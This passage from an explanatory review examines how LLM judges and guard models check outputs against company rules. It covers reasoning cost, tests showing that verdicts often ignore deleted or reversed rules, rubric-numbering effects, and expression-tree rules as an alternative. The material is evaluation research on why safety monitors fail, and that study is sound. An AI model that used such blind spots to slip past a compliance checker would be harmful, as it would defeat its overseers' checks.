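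Written reasoning doesn't support the claim that a ready-made NLI model can check compliance, because a language model that writes out an argument isn't an existing NLI model. It also lacks the efficiency that made NLI attractive. In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B took an average of 0.24 seconds per case when it answered directly and 8.4 seconds when it reasoned in writing, about 35 times as long. In the company's checker, then, written reasoning mostly replaces the reduction to entailment.

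Developers have tried to get the benefit of written reasoning while generating less of it. LPG replaces it with ten internal steps, four for the user's intent and six for the rules. This raised its accuracy on the modified DynaBench from 68.1% to 72.2%, but LPG still got all four verdicts right in only 1.0% of the crossed groups. The judge in the other *AdaGuard* writes out its reasoning only for rules that it predicts will be difficult to apply. This could save a great deal of time, but a rule-blind model might classify a difficult case as easy, for example when a company has quietly reversed a familiar rule.

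Written reasoning also doesn't guarantee that the verdict depends on the rule. Qwen3-4B kept 18% of its verdicts after Li and colleagues deleted the rules that had been broken. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criteria for 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, so every verdict should have reversed too. Only 16.8% did with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty, but probably not enough to explain such low figures. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) found that judges' scores shifted when the researchers renumbered a rubric's levels without changing their meanings.

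*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) cites a finding that a rubric's text alone can predict a judge's labels on HealthBench. This is the equivalent of a hypothesis-only baseline for judges. It isn't necessarily a fault, because even an accurate judge will fail more responses on a criterion that is much harder to meet than another.

A company can at least inspect written reasoning. *ConsisGuard* (2026) separates whether the reasoning applies the policy correctly from whether the verdict follows from the reasoning, and calls the second "decision entailment". Once a model has written "The account is retail, the limit is $1,000 and the balance is $2,500, so the bank broke the rule", the verdict is easy to infer. The hard part is writing that sentence, and an entailment test between it and the verdict can't detect that the model used the wrong limit.

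The company can also take the rule out of the model's hands by writing it as an expression tree. For the bank, the tree would be:

violation = (retail AND balance of $1,000 or more) OR (institutional AND balance of $5,000 or more)

An NLI model could test "This is a retail account" against the description, and a program could compare the balance with the limits. If the bank swapped the limits, changing two numbers in the formula would update the verdicts. The model could still be insensitive to its hypothesis and call every account "retail", but testing it on one retail account and one institutional account could reveal that.
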